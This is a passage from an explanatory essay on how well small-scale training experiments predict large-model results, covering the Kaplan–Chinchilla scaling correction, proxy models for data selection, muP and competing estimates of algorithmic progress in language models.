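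With enough data, convolution seems to lose its advantage without becoming a handicap, though many people took the 2020 results to mean that it becomes one at scale. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained modern convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet, matching the published results of Vision Transformers with similar compute budgets. The comparison covers only one benchmark and relies on published scores for the Transformers. The convolutional networks that lost in 2020 were an older design, so part of the apparent crossover came from comparing a new architecture with one that could still be improved.

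## Can small experiments predict what works at large scale?

A developer can usually afford only one full-size training run, so it chooses the data, architecture and settings based on the results of smaller experiments. This is risky if the best choice changes with size, as it does for some data filters. In one of the most extensive open tests, results from small models correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for larger models about 80% of the time, but the larger models had only a billion parameters.

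### Proxy models and fitted curves

A proxy model is a small model trained to predict which choices will work in a large one. The simplest method is to train one proxy for each option, all at the same size, and adopt the option whose proxy performs best. The alternative is to train proxies of several sizes for each option, fit a scaling law to their losses, and adopt the option with the best predicted result at the target size. To predict a benchmark score, researchers add a second, S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy.

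Small experiments use far less compute than large ones. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

As the invented example of methods A and B showed, a researcher needs results at more than one size to see a trend. The sizes also need to be far enough apart. B's loss was 0.30 higher than A's at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 0.085 higher at $10^{20}$. If chance moves each run's loss by about 0.02, the change in the gap is uncertain by about 0.04, so a fall of 0.215 is a clear trend. If the researcher had compared $10^{18}$ with $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, the gap would have shrunk by only 0.06, which could be chance. She also needs at least three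 sizes to fit a scaling law with a floor, because it has three unknowns. Lourie and colleagues therefore prefer a few sizes that are far apart to many that are close together.

### The advice that made models too large

The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 came with advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

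With 100 times the compute, a developer should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, including DeepMind's Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
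| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both exponents should be about 0.5, so a model trained with 100 times the compute should have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the text. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

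The Chinchilla paper's loss formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. It puts Gopher's loss about 0.30 above the floor, with 0.05 due to limited model size and 0.25 due to limited text. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16. The oversized models also cost more to run. Making models too large for their training text was probably the most expensive known mistake in extrapolating from small models.

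### Where the error came from

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the mistake and found its causes by removing them one at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on one of two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
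|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiments | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first problem was how to count parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because the results then followed a cleaner trend. They also left out the last layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These layers hold most of a small model's parameters but only a small share of a large one's. A formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a total of 5.7 million parameters for a model with 1 million outside these layers, and 1.05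 billion for a model with 1 billion outside them. Between these two models, the counted size therefore grows 1,000-fold, while the true size grows only about 180-fold.

Pearce and Song converted the Chinchilla law to the 2020 way of counting, which leaves out embeddings, and fitted a power law over the model sizes used in 2020. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

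The second problem was the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues generally used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so it would finish training before the learning rate had reached a tenth of its full value. Small models had to train much longer to get past the warmup, which made them appear to need almost as much text as bigger models.

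Batch size caused a similar distortion. Most of the 2020 runs used about 524,000 tokens per update, so the same small model would get only about 190 updates from 100 million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and applied a correction that lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead tuned the batch size, learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging settings for each model size, which brought the exponent to about 0.5.

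Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate normally decays during training, but the 2020 schedule spread this decay over 131 billion tokens, so the rate hardly decayed in shorter runs. Correcting the schedule lowers the loss, but it barely changed the exponent in Porian and colleagues' experiments, and Pearce and Song also found little effect. Pearce and Song consider the parameter count the main cause, whereas in the table the last layer accounts for less than half of the fall. The two analyses started from different versions of the 2020 exponent, so their shares aren't directly comparable.

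These faults changed the advice because they affected small models most, which tilted the curve. Raising every model's loss by the same proportion would not have changed it. Small models could have given the correct exponent all along. Porian and colleagues recovered it with less than $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per run, about 20,000 times less than Chinchilla took, though they knew which answer they were looking for. Researchers are still revising the loss formula, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that fits and extrapolates better than the Chinchilla formula in most of its tests.

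### How often proxies pick the better dataset

A proxy can rank options correctly even if it predicts their exact scores badly. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models rank training datasets correctly. They trained 1,050 models on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and compared average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced better small models was also better at 1 billion parameters.

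Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. Some of the mistakes must involve near-ties, since the accuracy of billion-parameter models trained on the same data could vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

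Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes, and none led to better decisions than using a single size with the same compute. This seems to contradict the case for using a series of sizes, but a likely explanation is that few datasets change rank between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so the slopes of the curves add little information and fitting them adds noise. The slopes would matter more over a wider range. The billion-parameter models each took about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to train, roughly a millionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

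Reliability also depended on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs used. Rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were predictable only from partly trained models of the target size. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, often improved predictions.

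### A small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size, but a developer would tune the settings for the dataset it chose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore tuned each large model separately for its dataset. They completed more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets, with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

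With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between dataset rankings from small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Picking only the top few datasets from such a ranking could raise loss by more than 0.25. In one comparison, slightly raising the learning rate without changing the model's size reversed the order of a well-known dataset and a version with stricter removal of duplicates.

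A single training step shows how this can happen. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation text and $H$ the curvature of the validation loss, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes that loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Suppose the change in loss is $-1.0\eta + 5\eta^2$ for one dataset and $-0.8\eta + 2\eta^2$ for another. The first dataset reduces the loss more at $\eta = 0.01$, by 0.0095 compared with 0.0078, but the second reduces it more at $\eta = 0.1$, by 0.06 compared with 0.05.

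Wang and colleagues propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. The second term then nearly vanishes, and the ranking depends on how well the training data matches the validation text. The proxies rank the datasets better even though they learn less. At learning rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation between their rankings and those of the tuned large models rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy.

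The proof that the ranking survives an increase in width covers only a simplified network. The experiments also used each text only once, so they don't test what happens when a filtered dataset runs out and has to be repeated, which is when filters lost their advantage. And since a low learning rate favours data similar to the validation text, a poorly chosen validation set could favour the wrong data.

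### Predicting reasoning from a small model

Small models fail at most hard reasoning problems, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how larger models will perform. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked a billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, during training. Its accuracy was noisy and tended to fall, while larger models trained on the same data improved steadily.

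One method has a strong model write a solution, then measures how well the small model predicts that text. Tokens count for more if the strong model assigned them high probability, which reduces the influence of formatting and arbitrary wording. On the 25 datasets from Magnusson and colleagues, this method picked the better of two datasets 80.8% of the time. Five other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

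That test had a target of 1.2 billion parameters and used two fairly easy question sets, because harder benchmarks were too noisy at that size. For harder problems, Koh and colleagues used a billion-parameter proxy to predict how models with 13 and 32 billion parameters improved as they trained on more of the same text, with average errors between 1.3 and 1.5. This would help a developer decide whether to keep training, which is a different task from choosing between two methods. But the team also tested the fitted relationship on one new dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter target, and it predicted the scores with low error.

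### Are the small models just badly tuned?

Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments have an undeservedly poor reputation because researchers rarely tune small models well enough. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 random hyperparameter settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 settings the law was unreliable, with 64 it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

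Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings at each size has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A method that is hard to tune would therefore look worse than it is in small models, and part of its apparent improvement with size would come from easier tuning.

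Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old question about Transformers, whether the layers that normalise the network's internal values should come before or after each main computation. The field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie's team reached the same answer by testing hundreds of settings at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using as much compute in total as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model.

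Within the range Lourie and colleagues tested, normalising first scaled better than normalising afterwards. When they extrapolated, normalising first stayed ahead if the two designs shared a loss floor, but normalising afterwards eventually won if the floors could differ. They chose normalising first because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data, and they already knew the accepted answer. If the question had been open, the same curves would not have shown whether normalising afterwards would win at larger scale. They acknowledge that estimates of the floor vary widely between samples of small runs, and that distant extrapolations depend heavily on the floor.

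They also limit their claim to changes in the model. If the training data stays the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so a researcher can compare architectures by loss alone. If the data changes, loss is no longer a reliable basis for comparison. Predicting benchmark scores directly isn't reliable either, since an earlier study they cite found that as few as 39% of tasks scale predictably.

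### Carrying settings up to a larger model

Tuning a small model is of limited use if the large one needs different settings. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes with width, the number of units in a layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrow network gave very poor results in the wide one.

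A unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and the sum can stay the same size as $n$ grows if each weight is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training updates are coordinated, so their effects add up in proportion to $n$. A change to each weight that is harmless in a narrow layer can therefore be far too large in a wide one.

The maximal update parametrization, or muP, compensates with a separate rule for each type of layer. With the Adam optimizer, it sets the hidden layers' learning rate by dividing a master rate by their width, so a learning rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192. Other rules adjust the starting weights and the attention calculation. The best master rate then stays nearly the same at every width, so a researcher can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

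Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The method doesn't cover dropout or weight decay, the settings may not carry over to different data or tasks, and a new optimizer may need its own rules for transferring them. Theory supports transferring settings across widths, but the evidence for transferring them across depth, batch size and training length comes from experiments with Transformers.

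muP makes comparisons between sizes fairer, because a method no longer falls behind just because its learning rate was wrong for the larger model. That may be why Muon's lead over AdamW held steady in the experiment that adjusted settings for width. But a real crossover between two well-tuned methods would still be there.

### What only a larger run can test

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that a controlled experiment with enough runs can establish that a change improves small models. Whether it also improves large ones is a question of external validity, which they say experiments on proxies alone can't answer. They argue that anyone who announces a scaling law is claiming that the pattern continues beyond the data, and has to check this with larger runs.

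The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from small proxy models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Other groups found that a scaling law stopped holding when the mix of training data changed, or that proxies were less reliable for choosing data when other training settings changed. If an ability appears only above some size, proxies below that size can't be used to study it.

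This is compatible with most of what Lourie and colleagues claim. Better tuning removes false reversals, but it can't rule out a real one in models larger than those tested. The 2020 mistake supports both positions. It came mostly from poor settings and miscounting in small models, as Lourie and colleagues would expect. But the field corrected it only after Hoffmann and colleagues had trained models with up to 16 billion parameters, and the test that convinced people was Chinchilla itself.

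The larger run can be an intermediate size. A researcher can fit a curve to results from two or three small sizes, predict the result at ten times the compute, and check that prediction before using more compute. A correct prediction at that size is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger, and problems like those of MiniMax's hybrid model may appear only at larger scales. Developers can run such checks on only a few ideas, so they still rely on small experiments to choose which ones.

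## How much of measured algorithmic progress depends on compute?

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), training methods for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in the decade after 2012. Later experiments with small models, combined with estimates from the literature, could account for less than a 100-fold gain. One explanation for the discrepancy is that a few changes save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so small experiments greatly understate their benefit.

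### Where the 22,000 came from

Ho and colleagues inferred progress mostly from other people's results. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training text, publication date and perplexity on standard samples of Wikipedia or newspaper text. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each year of progress acts like a larger model and a larger dataset:

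$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{aY})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bY})^{\beta}}$$

Here $Y$ is the number of years since a reference date. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one with the same size and data, the fit attributes the difference to $a$ and $b$. Since compute is proportional to $ND$, the compute needed for a given loss halves every $\ln 2/(a+b)$ years. The central estimate of this halving time was 8.4 months.

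Extending a rate like this from 2014 to 2023 gives about 14 halvings, or a 22,000-fold gain. Later papers quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the period the models cover. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, because nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The rate is also uncertain. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, a 5-month halving time would give a 3-million-fold gain, and a 14-month one would give a 210-fold gain. The conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

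The formula also assumes that a year of progress is worth the same multiple of compute in small and large models. Ho and colleagues warned that this might be wrong. They tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well, so the published results couldn't show whether the assumption holds.

### Small changes in small models

Gundlach and colleagues instead ran experiments on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. It needed 1.87 times the compute when it normalised after each main computation instead of before, and 1.67 times when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW. An older way of encoding word positions took 1.44 times the compute, and an older activation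 function took 1.17 times. Changing the learning rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

Multiplying such figures together overstates the total. Four of the changes should have been worth 3.55 times by multiplication, but a "retro" Transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T. (The 1.33 comes from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7, so the size of the discount is uncertain.)

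Going all the way back to an LSTM, the network that Transformers replaced, increased the training compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better tokenizers brings the total gain to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The gap between LSTMs and Transformers

An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers $c$, its cell state, from one token to the next:

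$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The new content is $g_t$, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its previous output. The network keeps an old number almost unchanged if $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, and overwrites it if $f_t$ is near 0 and $i_t$ is near 1.

The LSTM's disadvantage grew from 7.9 to 29 times over the range of losses that Gundlach and colleagues compared, because its loss falls more slowly with compute than the Transformers' does. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. With these exponents, the modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power of about 0.39, so a million times more compute multiplies the gain by about 200. Its gain over the retro Transformer grows as compute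 to the power of about 0.04, so the same increase in compute only about doubles it.

The gain from switching to Transformers is about 77 times when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues say this is slightly above a gain of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But the closest figure in Ho and colleagues' paper is 61, which comes from an earlier study of translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2, from a formula in which the gain barely changes with compute, rising from 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2 at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

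At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, their curves and literature estimates give a 3,360-fold total gain. Because the individual gains multiply, they are easier to compare as doublings, which add.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
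| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The gain from the Chinchilla correction assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice on model size. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction barely reduces the compute needed at $10^{19}$ FLOP, but reduces it by a factor of about 7 at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

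The reconstructed total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. For someone training with only $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. Some articles quote larger totals from an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2025. Forethought reports that version's figures as 21,400 with the actual growth in compute and 155 with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP.

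### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing only the budget, at the historical rate. In the first year, an LSTM would need 100 times the compute to match it. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, this multiple grows about 63% a year, so it would reach about 1,150 after five years. Measured against the LSTM, the company's algorithms would appear to improve exponentially.

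Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dense Transformer needs twice the compute at every scale, so the multiple measured against it is 2 in both the first year and the fifth, which means no progress. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the dense Transformer shows whether the company's methods have improved on what it could already do. A forecast that extends the first trend could correctly predict a growing multiple even if nobody invents anything.

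### How far the curves extend

The total of 3,360 comes from extrapolating far beyond these small models. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and took about $10^{17}$ FLOP to train at the experiments' 40 tokens per parameter, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Even the gap of 29, at a reducible loss of 2.5, seems to involve some extrapolation, since the fitted LSTM curve reaches that loss only at about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000 estimate, objected in Epoch AI's newsletter to "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and noted that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

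Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes affect the total gain by changing the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction. When the curve still had to pass through the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but the altered curves no longer matched the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in both cases.

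The measured gain also depends on which model gets the 2023 budget. By the published coefficients, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times that budget to match a retro Transformer trained with it. If the LSTM gets the 2023 budget instead, the Transformer can match it with about 1/230 of the compute. The total of 3,360 corresponds to the first comparison.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer because two layers did worse at every size tested, but those models were small, and depth might still help a large LSTM. It also trained on the text 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the Transformer, which may have made longer patterns harder to learn.

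The study probably also lowers the total by leaving out gains from better training data and by counting mixture-of-experts as a fixed factor of 2. Replacing that 2 with the factor of about 7 that Tian and colleagues estimated at $10^{22}$ FLOP would raise the total to nearly 12,000 and make more of it depend on scale, although that estimate comes from newer designs than the study covers.

### Is the original estimate biased?

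The 22,000 figure may itself be inaccurate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula treats all models from the same year as equally efficient. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well those methods work. If laboratories with better methods use more data, the fit attributes some of the gain from those methods to data and understates progress. If they use less data because their methods require less, the fit overstates progress.

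In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% when method quality and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Nobody knows whether the correlation is positive or negative for the actual models.

Whitfill first guesses that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Their fit gives a data exponent of 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37, and dividing by too small an exponent inflates the rate. A rate nine times lower would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold ($22{,}000^{1/9} \approx 3$). That is hard to believe, since small experiments already show a 7.9-fold gain.

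The comparison of exponents is also weak evidence of bias, as Whitfill partly acknowledges by calling it a first pass. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no loss floor, which by itself lowers the exponent. Near Chinchilla's size and data, the Chinchilla formula implies that total loss, including the floor, falls with an exponent of only about 0.02 in data. Leaving out the floor lowers both the exponent and the estimated yearly improvement, so the ratio of the two can still be about right. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor barely changed their halving time. The selection problem remains, however, and Ho called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

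### Better data or better algorithms?

In the same newsletter, Ho drew on Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* to argue that better data may explain most recent progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on this data. Ho thinks scale dependence matters too, but isn't sure that either explanation accounts for the numbers.

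In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training models with combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs. Patel and Han also warn that small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones do, as Mohri and colleagues' filtering experiments suggest.

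They measured accuracy on fairly easy benchmarks, whereas the 22,000 figure came from perplexity on fixed text samples. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data improves this kind of perplexity only slightly. If so, data could explain much of the progress on benchmarks without explaining the 22,000 figure.

Byrnes attributes large gains to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and perhaps a factor of 10 to all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Nanochat cost about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a factor of about 600. He suggests this is the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software optimisation and 8 from better data. These factors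 are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes says he is no expert.

He also considers the 8-month halving time mostly an artefact, because growing compute makes a one-time switch to Transformers look like continuing progress. A commenter objected that the data from Ho and colleagues include models from the same year trained with different amounts of compute, so a fit should be able to separate time from compute. That is true in principle, but year and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the separation is unreliable.

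### What a small experiment would have found

For most component changes, a small experiment would have given about the right answer. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports further evidence from a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. The winning changes gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and none clearly depended on scale. But the earlier study tested most of its changes across sizes only as a bundle, so a gain that grew with size could have offset one that shrank.

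A researcher working at small scale would have misjudged the two largest gains in different ways. The Transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP, so she would have chosen it, but a single comparison would not have suggested a gain in the hundreds. The Chinchilla correction gave almost no benefit at $10^{19}$ FLOP, so she could have tested it carefully and found no reason to adopt it. Byrnes suggests that this is partly why the field took until 2022 to make the correction.

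These studies covered only changes that researchers had kept. Gundlach acknowledges that his team chose improvements that had proved historically important, which favours ideas that work at scale. An idea that hurt small models but would have helped large ones was unlikely to be included. The finding that most changes are scale-invariant therefore applies to ideas that developers kept, and can't be used to estimate how many discarded ideas would have improved with more compute.

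## What is efficiency research worth when compute growth slows or is restricted?

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct to two changes whose benefit grew with training budgets. If budgets stop growing, so does the benefit of such changes. A change that saves compute at any scale becomes more valuable, because growing budgets no longer provide the same gain. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* describes an earlier slowdown in the growth of the largest training runs once they passed about $10^{22}$ FLOP, possibly because bigger runs needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

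### How long a saving lasts

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year, a developer without the method can get the same result by waiting $\ln 3/\ln 4 = 0.79$ years, or about 9.5 months. At 1.3-fold growth, the wait is 4.2 years. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a figure of 63% a year for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, and the last column of the table adjusts that figure for each rate of budget growth.

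| Growth in compute | Time for growth to match a 3-fold saving | Growth in the Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 9.5 months | about 60% a year |
| 1.3-fold a year | 4.2 years | about 9% a year |
| none | never | none |

The saving still multiplies later compute budgets, so a developer who keeps it secret stays 9.5 months ahead of a rival with the same chips when compute growth is fast, or 4.2 years ahead when it is slow. Most savings are smaller. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. A 1.2-fold saving is equivalent to about seven weeks of fast growth or eight months of slow growth.

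Ideas that lose their advantage with scale also stay useful longer if compute growth slows. Mohri and colleagues estimated that training on unfiltered web text would start to outperform training on text passed through a standard filter at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, so the filter remains useful if training budgets never reach that level.

### If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP

Forethought used the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if compute budgets had been frozen. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the budgets developers actually used, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The freeze would have eliminated about half of the doublings.

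The revised paper gives a total of 3,360 at the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The total grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.33 in its fitted curves, so it would be about 150 at $10^{18}$ FLOP and between 8,000 and 9,000 at $2 \times 10^{23}$, roughly the 2025 budget on the same trend. The revision cuts the figure for growing budgets by more than half but barely changes the figure for frozen compute, which depends on much less extrapolation. With the revised figures, a freeze would have removed about 45% of the doublings.

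Neither version implies that efficiency would double every 13 months if compute stopped growing now, because nearly all of the 150-fold gain comes from switching to Transformers, which can happen only once. By the same curves, a team that had already switched and stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP would have gained less than threefold from everything else.

That low figure leaves out better data. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from newer datasets and recipes multiply, efficiency at $10^{19}$ FLOP rose about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025 without extra compute, which also happens to be a doubling every 13 months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a likelier reason than scale-dependent algorithms. So a freeze would probably hurt the search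 for new architectures more than work on data, although the value of better data may also depend on scale.

### DeepSeek under export controls

US export controls provide a partial test with real models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China with slower chip-to-chip links to comply with US rules. Josephson reports that V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100, about 11 times as many.

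Sparse routing can account for nearly all of the 11-fold difference in chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama, a dense model, uses 405 billion, about 11 times as many, and both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, each chip performed about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in both runs. DeepSeek therefore got about as much useful computation per hour from a restricted chip as Meta got from an unrestricted one.

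They did this partly with mixed precision, which stores many of the numbers in a shorter format so the chip can process them faster. Other developers had already tried that, and sparse routing dated from 2017. DeepSeek's own contributions included multi-head latent attention, which it had introduced in its previous model, and a new way to balance the load between experts. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values that a Transformer stores for earlier tokens. This mainly saves memory when the model is in use, so its value depends more on the length of the text than on the size of the training run.

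By the formula from Tian and colleagues, mixture-of-experts already helps at small scale, and its gain grows with compute. The formula puts the gain at about 4.6 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, which a small laboratory would notice, and at about 12 at V3's $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula. Josephson classes DeepSeek's most important savings as compute-dependent, meaning that they do little or nothing at small scale, which is too strong for mixture-of-experts. Still, if the controls had held DeepSeek to much smaller runs, they would have reduced the value of its best saving as well as its compute.

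The controls never came close to that. V3 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3. The GPU-hours cover only the final run, so we can't tell from them how much compute DeepSeek had for experiments. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress but not stop it, by making large improvements harder to find and confirm, and DeepSeek's record is consistent with that.

DeepSeek also benefited from compute that others had used, because V3's training data included some answers written by OpenAI's models. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, can take much less compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small copy of BERT that kept 97% of its abilities using 3% of the original training compute. He thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, though he also cites an argument that it is not the only reason Chinese developers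 catch up. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what would happen if every developer's compute were limited, because followers would then have no stronger model to learn from.

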